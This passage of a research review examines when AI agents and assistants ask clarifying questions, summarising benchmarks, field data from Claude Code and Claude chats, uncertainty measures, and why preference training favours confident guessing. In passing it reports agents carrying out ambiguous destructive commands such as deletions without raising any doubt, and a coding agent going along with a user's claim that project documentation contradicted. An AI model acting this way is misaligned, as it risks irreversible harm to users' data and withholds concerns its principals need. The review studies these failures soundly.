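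All these figures depend on how the user is simulated. When Dai and colleagues replaced the simulator with real people, three models succeeded 41 per cent of the time on average, close to the 42 per cent they achieved with the simulator. But when the simulated user's wishes stayed fixed throughout the conversation, GPT-5.4's combined score rose from 0.98 to 1.22. The ranking of models is therefore probably more reliable than the absolute rates.

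### Agents that can ask while they work

Agents that write code or edit files can look for missing information instead of asking for it. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to shorten 500 real reports of bugs and missing features in open-source Python projects into summaries too vague to act on. A simulated user had the full report and knew which files needed changing. Automatic tests checked whether the agent had solved the problem.

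The six models almost never asked questions when given ordinary instructions, which list steps such as exploring the code and reproducing the error. The researchers then tested three versions of the instructions that mentioned questions. The neutral version allowed questions if anything was unclear, the moderate one told the agent to check carefully for missing information, and the strong one told it that success depended on having every detail. Each agent received either a full report or a vague one. In the table, the first figure is the share of vague reports on which the agent failed to ask, and the second is the share of full reports on which it asked needlessly.

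| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% / 8% | 42% / 10% | 18% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% / 0% | 9% / 24% | 10% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% / 0% | 90% / 2% | 66% / 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% / 30% | 83% / 8% | 94% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% / 46% | 9% / 95% | 6% / 93% |

Stronger encouragement to ask changed how much most models asked, but usually did not make them better at telling vague reports from full ones. Llama 3.1 asked about nearly everything, and DeepSeek-V2 asked less when the instructions urged it more strongly to ask. Only Claude Sonnet 4, under the strong instructions, kept both errors, asking about full reports and failing to ask about vague ones, below 20 per cent. The researchers counted only questions in the first three turns, so an agent that explored for longer before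 asking would be counted as not having asked. The results also don't show whether the other models failed to notice the gaps or noticed them and didn't ask.

To measure how much the answers helped, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the agents to ask. All six then solved more of the problems with vague reports. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 per cent of its success rate with full reports, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 about 80 per cent, DeepSeek-V2 59 per cent and Llama 3.1 54 per cent. These percentages are shares of each agent's full performance, not of the performance it lost when reports were vague. For example, an agent that solved 50 problems with full reports, 30 with vague ones and 40 after asking would reach 80 per cent of its full performance but recover only half of what it lost.

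The agents asked mainly about the program's expected behaviour or the nature of the error. Claude Sonnet 3.5 also asked which files to change in 9 per cent of cases, and Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V2 did so in about 30 per cent. An agent could often find the files itself, so this question is a poor use of the user's time, although the answer helped weaker models a good deal. The two Claude Sonnet models tended to explore the code first and ask only about what they could not find. Claude Sonnet 4 asked roughly four questions per report and Qwen 3 Coder roughly six, but they learned about the same amount. Llama 3.1 asked general questions, such as whether any workarounds existed, and learned little. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about details of the code that the user did not know.

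Qwen 3 Coder made poor use of some answers. When the user told it which files to change, it often searched the code for them anyway, and it solved slightly fewer problems than when it had not asked (52 per cent against 55). This suggests that an agent needs to change its plan in response to answers, as well as ask questions.

The artificial summaries leave out more detail than most vague reports in real life, which tend to keep some error messages or fragments of code. The models are also old by now. The newest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder, date from 2025.

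#### Long tasks with one or two details missing

*LHAW* used longer tasks and removed less information from each, usually one or two details. To check that each omission mattered, it ran agents several times on the altered task without help. It classed the omission as critical if every attempt failed, divergent if only some succeeded, and benign if the agents reliably worked out the missing detail. The final 285 variants come from three existing benchmarks: MCP-Atlas (software tool use), TheAgentCompany (simulated office work) and SWE-Bench Pro (coding problems). On these, the agents had a tool for questioning a simulated user, who would discuss only the removed details.

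The percentage in the table is the share of runs in which the agent asked. The figures in brackets are the percentages of tasks the agent completed in at least one of three attempts, first without the tool and then with it.

| Model | Software tools | Office work | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% (42 → 74) | 87% (34 → 40) | 81% (69 → 91) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% (47 → 78) | 48% (32 → 39) | not tested |
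| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% (39 → 71) | 79% (29 → 35) | 11% (79 → 79) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% (46 → 72) | 18% (32 → 37) | 12% (69 → 73) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% (44 → 65) | 32% (32 → 36) | 0% (73 → 72) |

A low rate of asking isn't always a fault, because the benign variants, which make up a fifth of the tool tasks and about a third of the coding tasks, need no question. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed only 45 per cent of the coding tasks with a critical detail missing when it couldn't ask, and 48 per cent when it could. Being able to ask raised GPT-5.2's completion rate on the same tasks from zero to 71 per cent.

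On the tool tasks, average success fell from 96 to 44 per cent when details were missing and recovered to 73 per cent with questions, so the answers restored a little over half of the loss. They restored about a fifth of the loss in office work and about a third in coding, but the comparison with full information is less exact in those two benchmarks because several variants share one original task.

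Claude Opus 4.5 gained almost as much as GPT-5.2 on the tool tasks, though it asked in fewer runs and asked fewer questions in each. A language model reviewed the questions and judged that GPT-5.2 had asked more than necessary in 38 per cent of the runs in which it asked. The most common fault across all models was packing several questions into one. The reviewing model flagged too little clarification in about a quarter of these runs, but in nearly half of those where the task then failed.

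The kind of gap also matters. In a trial with Gemini 3 Flash, the researchers compared deleting a detail with replacing it by a vague phrase, such as "the file" for a file name. Both changes removed the same information, but the agent succeeded on about 30 per cent of tasks with deletions and 19 per cent with vague phrases. The researchers suggest that an agent notices when a detail is missing but guesses confidently at what a vague phrase means. This counts against the view in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* that ambiguity is easier to notice than omission, though the trial did not measure noticing directly.

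#### Searching instead of asking

Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, tested agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. Their benchmark, DiscoBench, has 211 multi-step questions, mainly in Chinese. The researchers made the wording of one to three steps in each question ambiguous or factually wrong. For instance, they might replace the detail that identifies one work with a description that fits several. If the agent asks for clarification, a simulated user supplies a clue that resolves the problem.

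The questions contain 2.2 such problems on average. When their instructions did not hint at any ambiguity, the agents asked for clarification between 0.07 times per question (Qwen3.6-Max) and 0.84 times (Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro). An agent that goes wrong early may never reach the later problems, so the ideal number of requests is lower than 2.2, but most agents fell well short of that ideal. The best agent answered 43 per cent of the questions correctly. The five models retested on a version without the ambiguities scored 27 to 40 percentage points higher.

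Tao and colleagues ran the models at their highest available reasoning effort. More effort improved results, but the agents still did not ask reliably. Switching reasoning off therefore can't fully explain the reluctance to ask that Dai and colleagues found.

When the instructions warned about possible ambiguity, all ten models with usable results asked more questions. Their average score for detecting problems, which combines how many problems they asked about with how many of their questions were necessary, rose from 45 to 65 out of 100. The share of correct final answers rose only from 29 to 34 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 asked almost twice as often but did slightly worse overall. Qwen3.6-Max hardly ever asked, but nearly all its questions were good. A model's ability to write good questions seems largely separate from how often it asks them.

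At ambiguous steps, agents that searched and then asked got past the step 93 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for those that guessed directly and 52 per cent for those that searched repeatedly before guessing. Tao and colleagues infer that the heavy searchers had often found several candidates and failed to ask which one the user meant. That is plausible, but the agents chose their own approach, so harder steps may have prompted more searching. The simulated user was also unusually helpful, since the researchers had written a suitable clue for each problem. Agents found factual errors easier to spot than descriptions that fitted several things, presumably because search results contradict a false statement but are consistent with every reading of an ambiguous one.

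#### Stopping too early and asking too much

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) finds that agents that turn requests into database queries often stop asking questions while important ambiguities remain. Telling them to ask more helps, but with diminishing returns, and a fixed quota also leads to unhelpful questions. When told to ask ten questions, the agent asked on average 4.8 that addressed a real ambiguity, 2.9 about unimportant matters and 1.8 that the user could not answer.

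The gain from asking also depends on the task. In *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026), questions improved results slightly in an online shopping test and much more on tasks where the agent changes the state of a system. This agrees with the theory that a question is worth more when a mistake does more damage.

### What happens in real use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and found that the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Both rates rose with task complexity, but the agent's rose faster.

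People often describe this result with the phrase "twice as often", which refers to two different comparisons. In the main text, Anthropic reports that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The summary, reproduced by CFA UK, a professional body for investment analysts, instead compares Claude Code with its users. On the most complex tasks, it stops to ask more than twice as often as they interrupt it. Cosmic, a software company, puts these rates at 16.4 and 7.1 per cent of turns. Both comparisons can be true, but neither shows how often Claude Code asks when a request is unclear.

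Anthropic also had Claude classify the reasons for stopping in a sample of 500,000 turns. The most common were:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request passwords, tokens or other access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

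Only the third row is plainly about an unclear request. Offering a choice between approaches can also reveal what the user wants, though sometimes the agent may just be checking a technical decision. Agents ask for test results or passwords to get facts or access, and they ask for approval to defer to the user. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent of interruptions). In some of those cases, the agent presumably should have asked a question first.

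Anthropic warns that the rates should be interpreted cautiously. Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and product features such as Plan Mode may affect how often it asks. Claude also did the classifying, and privacy rules kept the researchers from checking the conversations by hand.

In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 249,834 conversations from the Claude website, dated 25 April to 9 May 2026, using a tool that shows researchers only grouped results. In 49.7 per cent of the conversations, something impeded or slowed the user's progress, which the researchers call friction. In 42.0 per cent of the conversations with friction, the user left something out and the model then misread the request. In another 18.8 per cent, the researchers traced the friction to the user's omission alone. Missing information therefore played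 a part in about 30 per cent of all the conversations.

The figure includes some conversations in which Claude did ask, because Shao and colleagues count rounds of clarification as friction too, so it doesn't measure how often Claude should have asked and didn't. They also did little to check the automatic labels. For each label, they adjusted the classifier's instructions until its labels matched theirs on ten sample conversations. Still, the figure suggests that incomplete requests routinely cause trouble, not just in tests designed to produce it.

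Users did most of the repair, taking active steps to resolve the friction in 79 per cent of the conversations where it occurred. Half of the time they corrected the model or supplied what was missing, and in a further 22 per cent they reworded the request. Direct corrections led to a good outcome in 62 per cent of cases, while rewording more often failed. One would expect this pattern if assistants tend to answer first and learn the intent from the user's reaction. That can be reasonable in a chat where a wrong answer does little harm, but 56 per cent of the conversations that Shao and colleagues could assess involved work with consequences for others or results that would be hard to undo.

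*Beyond Oracle Communication* includes 16,596 sessions over ten weeks with an agent deployed by a company. In sessions where the agent misunderstood the user, it took substantially more actions and people gave lower ratings.

### Why the laboratory and field results can both hold

The two kinds of study conflict less than they seem to, because they use different denominators. Laboratory researchers know which requests are unclear, so they can count how many an agent fails to ask about. Anthropic counted questions per turn, and nobody knows how many of those turns contained an unclear request. Suppose that 400 of every 1,000 turns on complex tasks did. An agent that asked in 164 turns, and only when the request was unclear, would still miss 236 of the 400, even though it asked more than twice as often as users who interrupted 71 times.

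Complexity also differs from vagueness, since a complex task can come with a thorough description and a short one, such as "delete the old reports", can be vague. Claude Code might ask more questions on complex tasks simply because they involve more decisions and need more passwords.

Part of the difference comes from the products and their instructions. Developers usually watch Claude Code at work, and its default settings make them approve each action, so a question interrupts them very little. In the tests by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, the standard instructions give an agent a list of steps to complete by itself. *LHAW* shows that such framing can have a strong effect. Over 300 runs on the tool tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when its instructions described a user sitting beside it, ready to help, and 124 when they described a busy executive. It completed more of the work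 with the user beside it. In both cases it asked more often when the missing detail was critical than when it was benign, so its questions seem to have depended on both the need for an answer and the burden on the user, roughly as the theory recommends.

The same model can raise doubts more or less often depending on the software it runs in. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested how coding agents respond when a user insists on something that the project's own documentation contradicts. Gemini 3.5 Flash went along without comment in three of six replies in Google's Gemini CLI, and in all six in another program, OpenCode. Six replies per program is a very small sample. Objecting is also different from asking a clarifying question, but both require the agent to raise a doubt with the user instead of carrying on.

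Finally, the rate of asking differs between models and can change a great deal from one version to the next. Under the neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked no questions on 81 per cent of the vague reports, and its successor asked none on about 44 per cent. Anthropic trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4 was the best of the six models at telling vague reports from full ones, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11 per cent of coding runs. Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for models released since September 2026.

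## Can models tell when a request is unclear?

An assistant asked to delete "old" reports may delete last year's without asking, either because it never considered that "old" could mean superseded or because it considered both readings and picked one. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents know when not to act, describes agents that carried out ambiguous destructive commands literally without first raising any doubt. One ambiguous verb in its tests is "clear", which for notifications could mean archive, delete, publish or resolve. The agents' behaviour alone does not show whether they had noticed the other meanings.

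The two faults need different remedies. An agent that misses the second reading needs a better way to find it, such as looking in the folder before deciding what "old" means. Telling it to ask more often won't help much, because it can't identify which requests are unclear. Llama 3.1 behaved roughly like this in tests by Vijayvargiya and colleagues. When strongly encouraged to ask questions, it did so for nearly every report, clear or vague. An agent that detects both readings and guesses anyway needs different instructions or a different reward, since better detection wouldn't change its behavior.

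### Noticing and asking

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) separates failing to notice ambiguity from failing to ask about it. Ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were given 1,000 factual questions, each question twice, in separate conversations. In one conversation the model just responded, and in the other it had to judge whether the question was ambiguous. Of the questions, 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. Most models recognised a majority of the ambiguous questions, often 60 to 80 per cent. But when they just responded, even the models that asked most often asked a clarifying question only about 5 per cent of the time.

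Su and Cardie conclude that models can recognise ambiguity but don't show it. The evidence that they can recognise it is weaker than this suggests, because several of the models also called more than half of the clear questions ambiguous. A model that labels 70 per cent of ambiguous questions and 60 per cent of clear ones as ambiguous can barely tell them apart. GPT-4 tended to call questions clear, correctly labelling about 90 per cent of the clear questions but at most 27 per cent of the ambiguous ones. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages improved the models' answers but made the models ask for clarification even less often, perhaps because a passage makes a question look answerable even when it supports only one reading.

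Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, recorded the internal activations of three small open models as they read ambiguous and clear questions. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on these activations, then sorted new questions correctly 91 to 97 per cent of the time. When the researchers altered the few activations that mattered most, the models shifted from answering ambiguous questions directly towards asking or refusing. The models therefore held information that they did not normally act on. That information may not have been about ambiguity itself, because the clear questions tended to include details such as a time or place, and the probe may partly have learned to detect those.

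Wen and colleagues found that research agents often failed to recognise that a question lacked critical information, and often went ahead without asking even when they did recognise it. When questions were vaguer, the agents took fewer search terms from the user's words and more from what they had learned in training. Their reports met the user's needs less well, but the cited sources supported the reports' claims about as often as they did for clearer questions. A user who checks the citations would therefore not discover that the agent had misread the question.

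An agent that notices the ambiguity and asks about it may still get the answer wrong. In *FinInteract*, Wang, Kwok and colleagues (2026) tested models on 173 questions about company filings. A question about Meta's operating income for 2023, for example, could refer to the whole company ($46.75 billion) or its Family of Apps segment ($62.87 billion). The models could search the filings and ask a simulated user yes-or-no questions. The models asked about the right kind of ambiguity more than 80 per cent of the time, yet the best model in the full runs gave the intended answer only 28.9 per cent of the time. Models told the intended meaning at the start scored between 90 and 95 per cent.

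Wang and colleagues infer that models fail to turn a clarified intent into the right answer, but the yes-or-no format probably explains part of the gap. The median question had four plausible readings, and a yes or no can only divide them into two groups, so one good question often could not identify the intended reading. But when the researchers forced GPT-5 to ask four questions, its score fell from 20.2 to 1.5 per cent.

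### Putting a number on the doubt

An assistant needs some measure of its uncertainty to decide when a question is worth asking. The probability that a language model assigns to each token is an obvious candidate, but it measures how likely the model is to write something, which can differ from how likely the user is to mean it. Suppose 70 per cent of users who say "old reports" mean last year's. A model that has learned always to choose the more likely reading will write "last year's" with a probability near one. The model also splits the probability of a single reading among its possible wordings, such as "last year's reports" and "the 2025 reports". Some developers do not disclose token probabilities.

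Another option is to ask the model directly whether it is certain, or how likely each reading is. This produces a belief in the sense used in assistance-game theory, but the model may not act on it.

A third option is to sample. The model interprets the request several times, with some randomness, and a program groups the interpretations that mean the same thing. The share of samples in each group serves as its probability p, and the entropy of these shares measures the uncertainty:

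H = −Σ p log₂ p

Suppose a model interprets "delete the old reports" ten times, and eight interpretations mean last year's reports while two mean superseded ones. Then

H = −(0.8 × log₂ 0.8) − (0.2 × log₂ 0.2) = 0.26 + 0.46 = 0.72 bits

A six-to-four split has an entropy of 0.97 bits, close to the one-bit maximum for two readings. If all ten agree, the entropy is zero.

Ten samples give only a rough estimate. A model that produces the second reading one time in five has an 11 per cent chance (0.8 to the tenth power) of never producing it in ten attempts, and the measured entropy would then be zero. More samples reduce this risk, but they cannot reveal a reading that the model is unable to produce. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) therefore distinguishes the readings that a request permits from those that a particular model can produce. If the model cannot produce the user's reading, its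 samples may all agree on a wrong one. An assistant that maintains an explicit, weighted list of possible intents can likewise omit the user's intent from the list.

### Separating ambiguity from ignorance

Sampled answers can also disagree because the model doesn't know a fact, which is no reason to ask the user. If it gives several answers to "Who won the US Open?", it may be unsure which event the user means, or it may not know who won. Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, designed a method called Intent-Sim to tell these cases apart. It works in four steps:

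1. The model writes a clarifying question about the request.
2. The model plays the user and answers that question ten times.
3. A second model groups the replies that mean the same thing.
4. The entropy of the groups becomes the uncertainty score, and the assistant asks about the requests with the highest scores.

The model samples possible user replies, not final answers, so a gap in its knowledge about who won should not raise the score. In one example, the model had to translate "There, on the trunk." It generated a question about what type of trunk the user meant, and its simulated replies split 60 to 40 between the back of a car and a storage chest. No reply mentioned a tree trunk, although the sentence could refer to one.

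Zhang and Choi tested the method with GPT-3 and two versions of Llama 2 on factual questions, translation from English to French, and judgements about whether one sentence follows from another. To study only the decision about when to ask, they had another model write the questions and the user's answers. That model could see the possible readings. They measured each method by AUROC, the probability that a request where clarification would help receives a higher score than one where it would not. AUROC is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect ones.

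Intent-Sim had the highest AUROC in four of the six combinations of task and model tested, but its values ranged only from 0.50 to 0.63. It did best with GPT-3 on factual questions, where clarifying the 30 per cent of questions it scored highest achieved 49 per cent of the improvement available from clarifying all of them, compared with 30 per cent for questions chosen at random. Ordinary sampling of final answers also achieved 49 per cent, so separating ambiguity from ignorance brought little practical gain in that case.

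The same experiments show why an assistant should not ask about every ambiguous request. When each reading counted equally, clarification raised GPT-3's accuracy on factual questions from 23 to 41 per cent. When the researchers sampled intents to resemble what people meant, clarification raised accuracy from 52 to 62 per cent. The gain was smaller because many ambiguous questions have one reading that most people intend, so the model was right more often without clarification. An assistant therefore needs to estimate how likely each reading is, as well as how many there are.

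### Token probabilities in the kitchen

*AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) compared several measures on 1,000 pairs of written instructions for a kitchen robot. In one pair, the clear instruction is to pour coffee into a ceramic mug, and the ambiguous one is to pour it into "a mug" when the kitchen has both a ceramic and a glass one. The robot should ask about preferences like this, but not about matters of common sense, such as whether to wash vegetables before making a salad.

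Three of the methods use conformal prediction, a statistical technique for choosing a set of plausible options. The model proposes next actions and the method gives each a score. Researchers use practice tasks, 100 in this study, to set a threshold for the scores. The actions that pass should include the right one with a probability the researchers choose. The robot performs the action if only one passes, and asks for clarification if several do.

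The robot usually asked either almost every time or almost never, whether or not the instruction was ambiguous. When the instruction was ambiguous about which object to use, the overlap between the options the method kept and the correct options was always below 20 per cent. The GPT models tended to give one action a much higher probability than the others, so the method kept only that action and the robot did not ask.

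A much simpler method, in which the model labels its preferred action "certain" or "uncertain", included the intended action more often than the three conformal methods in most cases. Ivanova and colleagues conclude that token probabilities measure uncertainty poorly. That is probably right for these tasks, but it cannot fully explain the results. One conformal method uses sampled answers instead of token probabilities and also did poorly, and the simple labels rarely distinguished the clear version of a task from the ambiguous one. The models tested, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small Llama models, are also several generations old.

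### A puzzle with look-alike pieces

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) examined newer models in a task where a person's words may fit several objects. A person sees a target pattern of four blocks and tells an AI which pieces to place. The AI sees 24 pieces, many of them similar, but can't see the target. The researchers replayed individual turns from recorded games with GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In a separate request, they asked each model how likely each piece was to be the one the person meant.

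GPT-4.1's stated belief was compared with its token probabilities on 554 placements, 53 per cent of which were correct. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. AUROC here is the probability that a correct placement receives higher confidence than a wrong one.

| Measure | Average confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 97% | 0.44 | 0.64 |
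| Token probability, rescaled | 53% | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Stated belief | 55% | 0.15 | 0.65 |

The raw token probabilities were far too high, but they ranked the placements about as well as the stated beliefs did, and the small differences in AUROC could be due to chance. An assistant that asks whenever its confidence falls below 90 per cent would seldom ask if it used the raw token probabilities, but one that asks about its least confident tenth of placements would do about equally well with either measure.

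#### What the stated belief registers

Poelitz and colleagues then varied the instructions from a full description with the piece's number to "Place the next piece." The entropy of the models' stated beliefs rose from 1.29 to 2.77 nats, where the maximum for 24 pieces is 3.18 (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The error rate rose from zero to 77 per cent. The models' stated beliefs clearly reflected the vagueness of the instruction.

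When the researchers added pieces that resembled the target, errors rose from 19 to 50 per cent, but the models' entropy rose only slightly, by at most about 0.2 nats at each of the two steps towards a more confusing board. The models often moved their probability from the right piece to a single look-alike, with nearly the same confidence as before, instead of dividing it among the similar pieces. This fits the suggestion in *LHAW* that agents notice a missing detail more readily than a phrase with several possible meanings.

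#### From belief to questions

The models were more likely to hold back from placing a piece when their stated belief was spread over more possibilities. But when the board was shown as an image, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on only 3.5 per cent of turns, GPT-5.5 on 6.2 per cent and GPT-5 on 16.7 per cent. All three hedged on fewer than 1 per cent of turns.

Entropy predicted wrong placements with an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.67, so asking or hedging whenever entropy is high would not solve the problem. Flagging every placement with above-median entropy would catch 57 to 68 per cent of the wrong ones, but also flag 41 to 48 per cent of the right ones.

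To see how people respond to such flags, Poelitz and colleagues had 210 participants read recorded games and decide whether to accept GPT-4.1's latest placement. Each participant saw one version of the AI's messages, and most could not see the board.

| The AI's message | Right placements accepted | Wrong placements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79% | 78% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
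| Description, plus hedges on about half of the wrong placements | 74% | 36% |
| Description, plus hedges when stated entropy was high | 60% | 50% |

With the original messages, people could not tell correct placements from wrong ones. A description helped, even though it expressed no doubt, because it let people compare the piece with what they had asked for. Hedges helped further when the researchers, who knew the answers, added them only to wrong placements. But hedges based on the model's own belief also made people reject correct placements.

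The researchers warn that such hedges can do more harm than good, but this study is an unusually hard test of the model's belief. Only 36 per cent of the placements were correct, and on these turns the stated belief predicted errors no better than chance. The differences between the last row and the description alone were also too small to rule out chance. The result is good evidence that hedges need to be well placed, but weaker evidence that a model's own hedges are harmful in general.

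### Using disagreement between models

If one model overlooks a possible meaning of a request, another may find it. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) puts each request to five different language models, groups their answers by meaning, and treats the request as unclear if the entropy is at least 0.45 nats. When four models agree and one differs, the entropy is 0.50 nats, equal to the 0.72 bits calculated above for an eight-to-two split, so the system in effect asks for clarification unless all five agree.

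Answers can differ because the model lacks knowledge as well as because the request is ambiguous, so a separate model also checks whether the request lacks essential information. The check for differing answers and the check for missing information disagreed on 52 per cent of the training requests, and another model decided those cases. For unclear requests, the system writes three candidate questions, simulates the user's answers and picks the question that reduces the entropy most.

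The full procedure can take up to 25 calls to language models for one request, so Yang and colleagues use it mainly to label about 10,000 examples. They then train a small model on these examples to decide whether to ask without measuring anything. On three sets of test requests, the trained model decided correctly 82, 87 and 65 per cent of the time. In the second set, 88 per cent of the requests needed clarification, so a model that always asked would have scored slightly higher than the trained one. In the third set, where half of the requests needed clarification, a version trained only on the entropy labels scored 49 per cent, while one trained on the combined labels scored 62. Disagreement between models seems to help in deciding whether to ask, but it seems unreliable when used alone.

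### Inferring the task well

An older result appears to contradict these findings. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022), Tamkin, Handa and colleagues had people and models label sentences X or Y by a rule they had to work out. For example, "The duck is in the canyon" mentions both an animal and an outdoor location, and either could determine the label. When a clear instruction named the feature, people did best, and the largest OpenAI models trained on human feedback came close. When there were only examples to learn from, up to 20 of them, the best of these models clearly outperformed people. Large models without such training and small models with it did much worse.

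These models were good at inferring an ambiguous task, but the test did not measure whether they could detect when their inference might be wrong. They had to answer X or Y every time and could not ask a question or express doubt. Until the examples show which feature matters, even an ideal learner is right only half the time, so a model that gives both features equal probability would get the same average score as one that gives nearly all the probability to one feature.

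The same applies to the old reports. Suppose 70 per cent of users mean last year's. One assistant assigns this a probability of 0.7, and another is certain of it. If neither can ask, both delete last year's reports and are right 70 per cent of the time. If they can ask, only the first has a reason to. Now suppose more context lets both guess correctly 90 per cent of the time, and the first assistant's probability rises to 0.9. It would still ask before a permanent deletion, because under the values assumed earlier, a question with a penalty of 1 is worth asking until the probability reaches about 97 per cent. The second would still delete without asking, and would delete the wrong reports 10 per cent of the time.

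## Why does feedback training reward confident guessing?

Many models can detect an unclear request but still answer it without asking for clarification. One explanation is that raters in preference training usually judge each reply as soon as it appears. At that point, a direct answer looks finished, while a clarifying question has not yet led to anything the rater can use.

### Judging a question before its answer

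Suppose a request has two readings, the rater has one of them in mind, and an assistant that guesses picks that one with probability 0.7. If a correct guess scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, guessing averages 0.7. If the rater judges a clarifying question before anyone answers it, finds it sensible but incomplete, and gives it 0.5, guessing scores higher on average.

Now suppose the rater answers the clarifying question and judges the exchange only after reading the final reply. That reply fits the rater's interpretation of the request and scores 1, minus a penalty c for the trouble of answering. Asking therefore scores higher than guessing if c is below 0.3.

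| When the rater judges | Guess | Question |
|---|---|---|
| After the first reply | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| After the final reply | 0.7 | 1 − c |

Feedback training rewards confident guessing because it judges each turn separately, before the user can answer a clarifying question. If a guess is right with probability p, this early judgement favours guessing whenever p is above 0.5, although asking is better until p reaches 1 − c, where c is the penalty for asking. When a request has only two possible readings, the likelier one has a probability of at least 0.5, so early judgement never favours asking.

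Preference training can turn this modest lean into a fixed habit. Suppose raters simply vote, and the 70 per cent whose reading matches the guess vote for it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model fits these votes by giving the guess a lead of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points. The language model that best balances reward against the penalty for drifting from its starting point is

π(reply) ∝ π₀(reply) × exp(r(reply)/β)

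where π₀ is the model before this training, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. At β = 0.1, a common setting in DPO, the lead multiplies the odds of guessing by about 4,800. A model that began by asking half the time would end up asking about once in 4,800 requests. Real training usually stops well short of this limit, but it moves in that direction.

Judging later does not fully solve the problem if raters can only vote. The 70 per cent of raters whose reading matched the guess would still slightly prefer it, because it spared them a question. Each of their votes reflects a gain of only c but counts as much as a vote from someone who lost 1 − c. The data also need to include how much each outcome was worth.

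Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, state the argument formally. Let θ be the user's goal, q the request, a the assistant's reply and o the user's response to it. An ideal assistant maximises the expected value of the whole conversation to its users, while preference training maximises the expected value of one reply to its raters:

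- ideal: E over users of U(θ, q, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …)
- preference training: E over raters of U(θ, q, a)

The second line leaves out everything after the first reply. It also replaces users with raters, who often have to guess what a stranger wanted. If 90 per cent of raters take "old reports" to mean last year's, but only 70 per cent of users do, guessing "last year's" will score 0.9 in the data. Even if the raters judged finished conversations, the question would score higher than the guess only if c were below 0.1.

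Herlihy and colleagues found that GPT-4 usually answered directly even when a request lacked details needed for a good answer. This fits the argument but doesn't test it, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's preference data. Herlihy and colleagues call the link with single-turn ratings a conjecture. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) call it speculation in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, and propose collecting ratings after simulated future turns instead.

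### What happened during preference training

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) was an early study that followed the effect through training. The researchers took 100 written conversations from each of three collections, in which crowdworkers gave emotional support, teachers gave English lessons, or one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity. For each message the supporter, teacher or persuader had written, they gave a language model the conversation up to that point and had it write the next message in that role, so that every model message had a human counterpart from the same situation.

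GPT-4 then labelled the messages for clarifying questions about what the other person had meant, follow-up questions asking for more about something already understood, and acknowledgements such as "I see". Teachers asked clarifying questions in 3.8 per cent of their messages, and GPT-3.5 did so in 0.6 per cent. In the other two collections, GPT-3.5 never asked one.

A model could match the human rate and still ask at the wrong moments, so the researchers also measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

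κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when model and human always make the same choice and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict.

To look for a cause, Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, first with supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, a set of example dialogues, and then with DPO on UltraFeedback, a set of preference data. They saved ten versions from each stage and reran the emotional-support conversations with each one. More supervised fine-tuning had no detectable effect on agreement, but as DPO proceeded, agreement fell for all three kinds of message. The correlation between DPO training steps and agreement was −0.78 for clarifying questions and −0.70 for follow-up questions (−1 would be a perfectly linear fall).

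They also examined Llama 7B models that other researchers had trained on human ratings. After training with PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm used in much early RLHF, the three kinds of message became 7 per cent less frequent on average, and agreement fell by 39 per cent. After DPO, frequency fell by 12 per cent and agreement by 42.5 per cent. These averages don't show what happened to clarifying questions alone.

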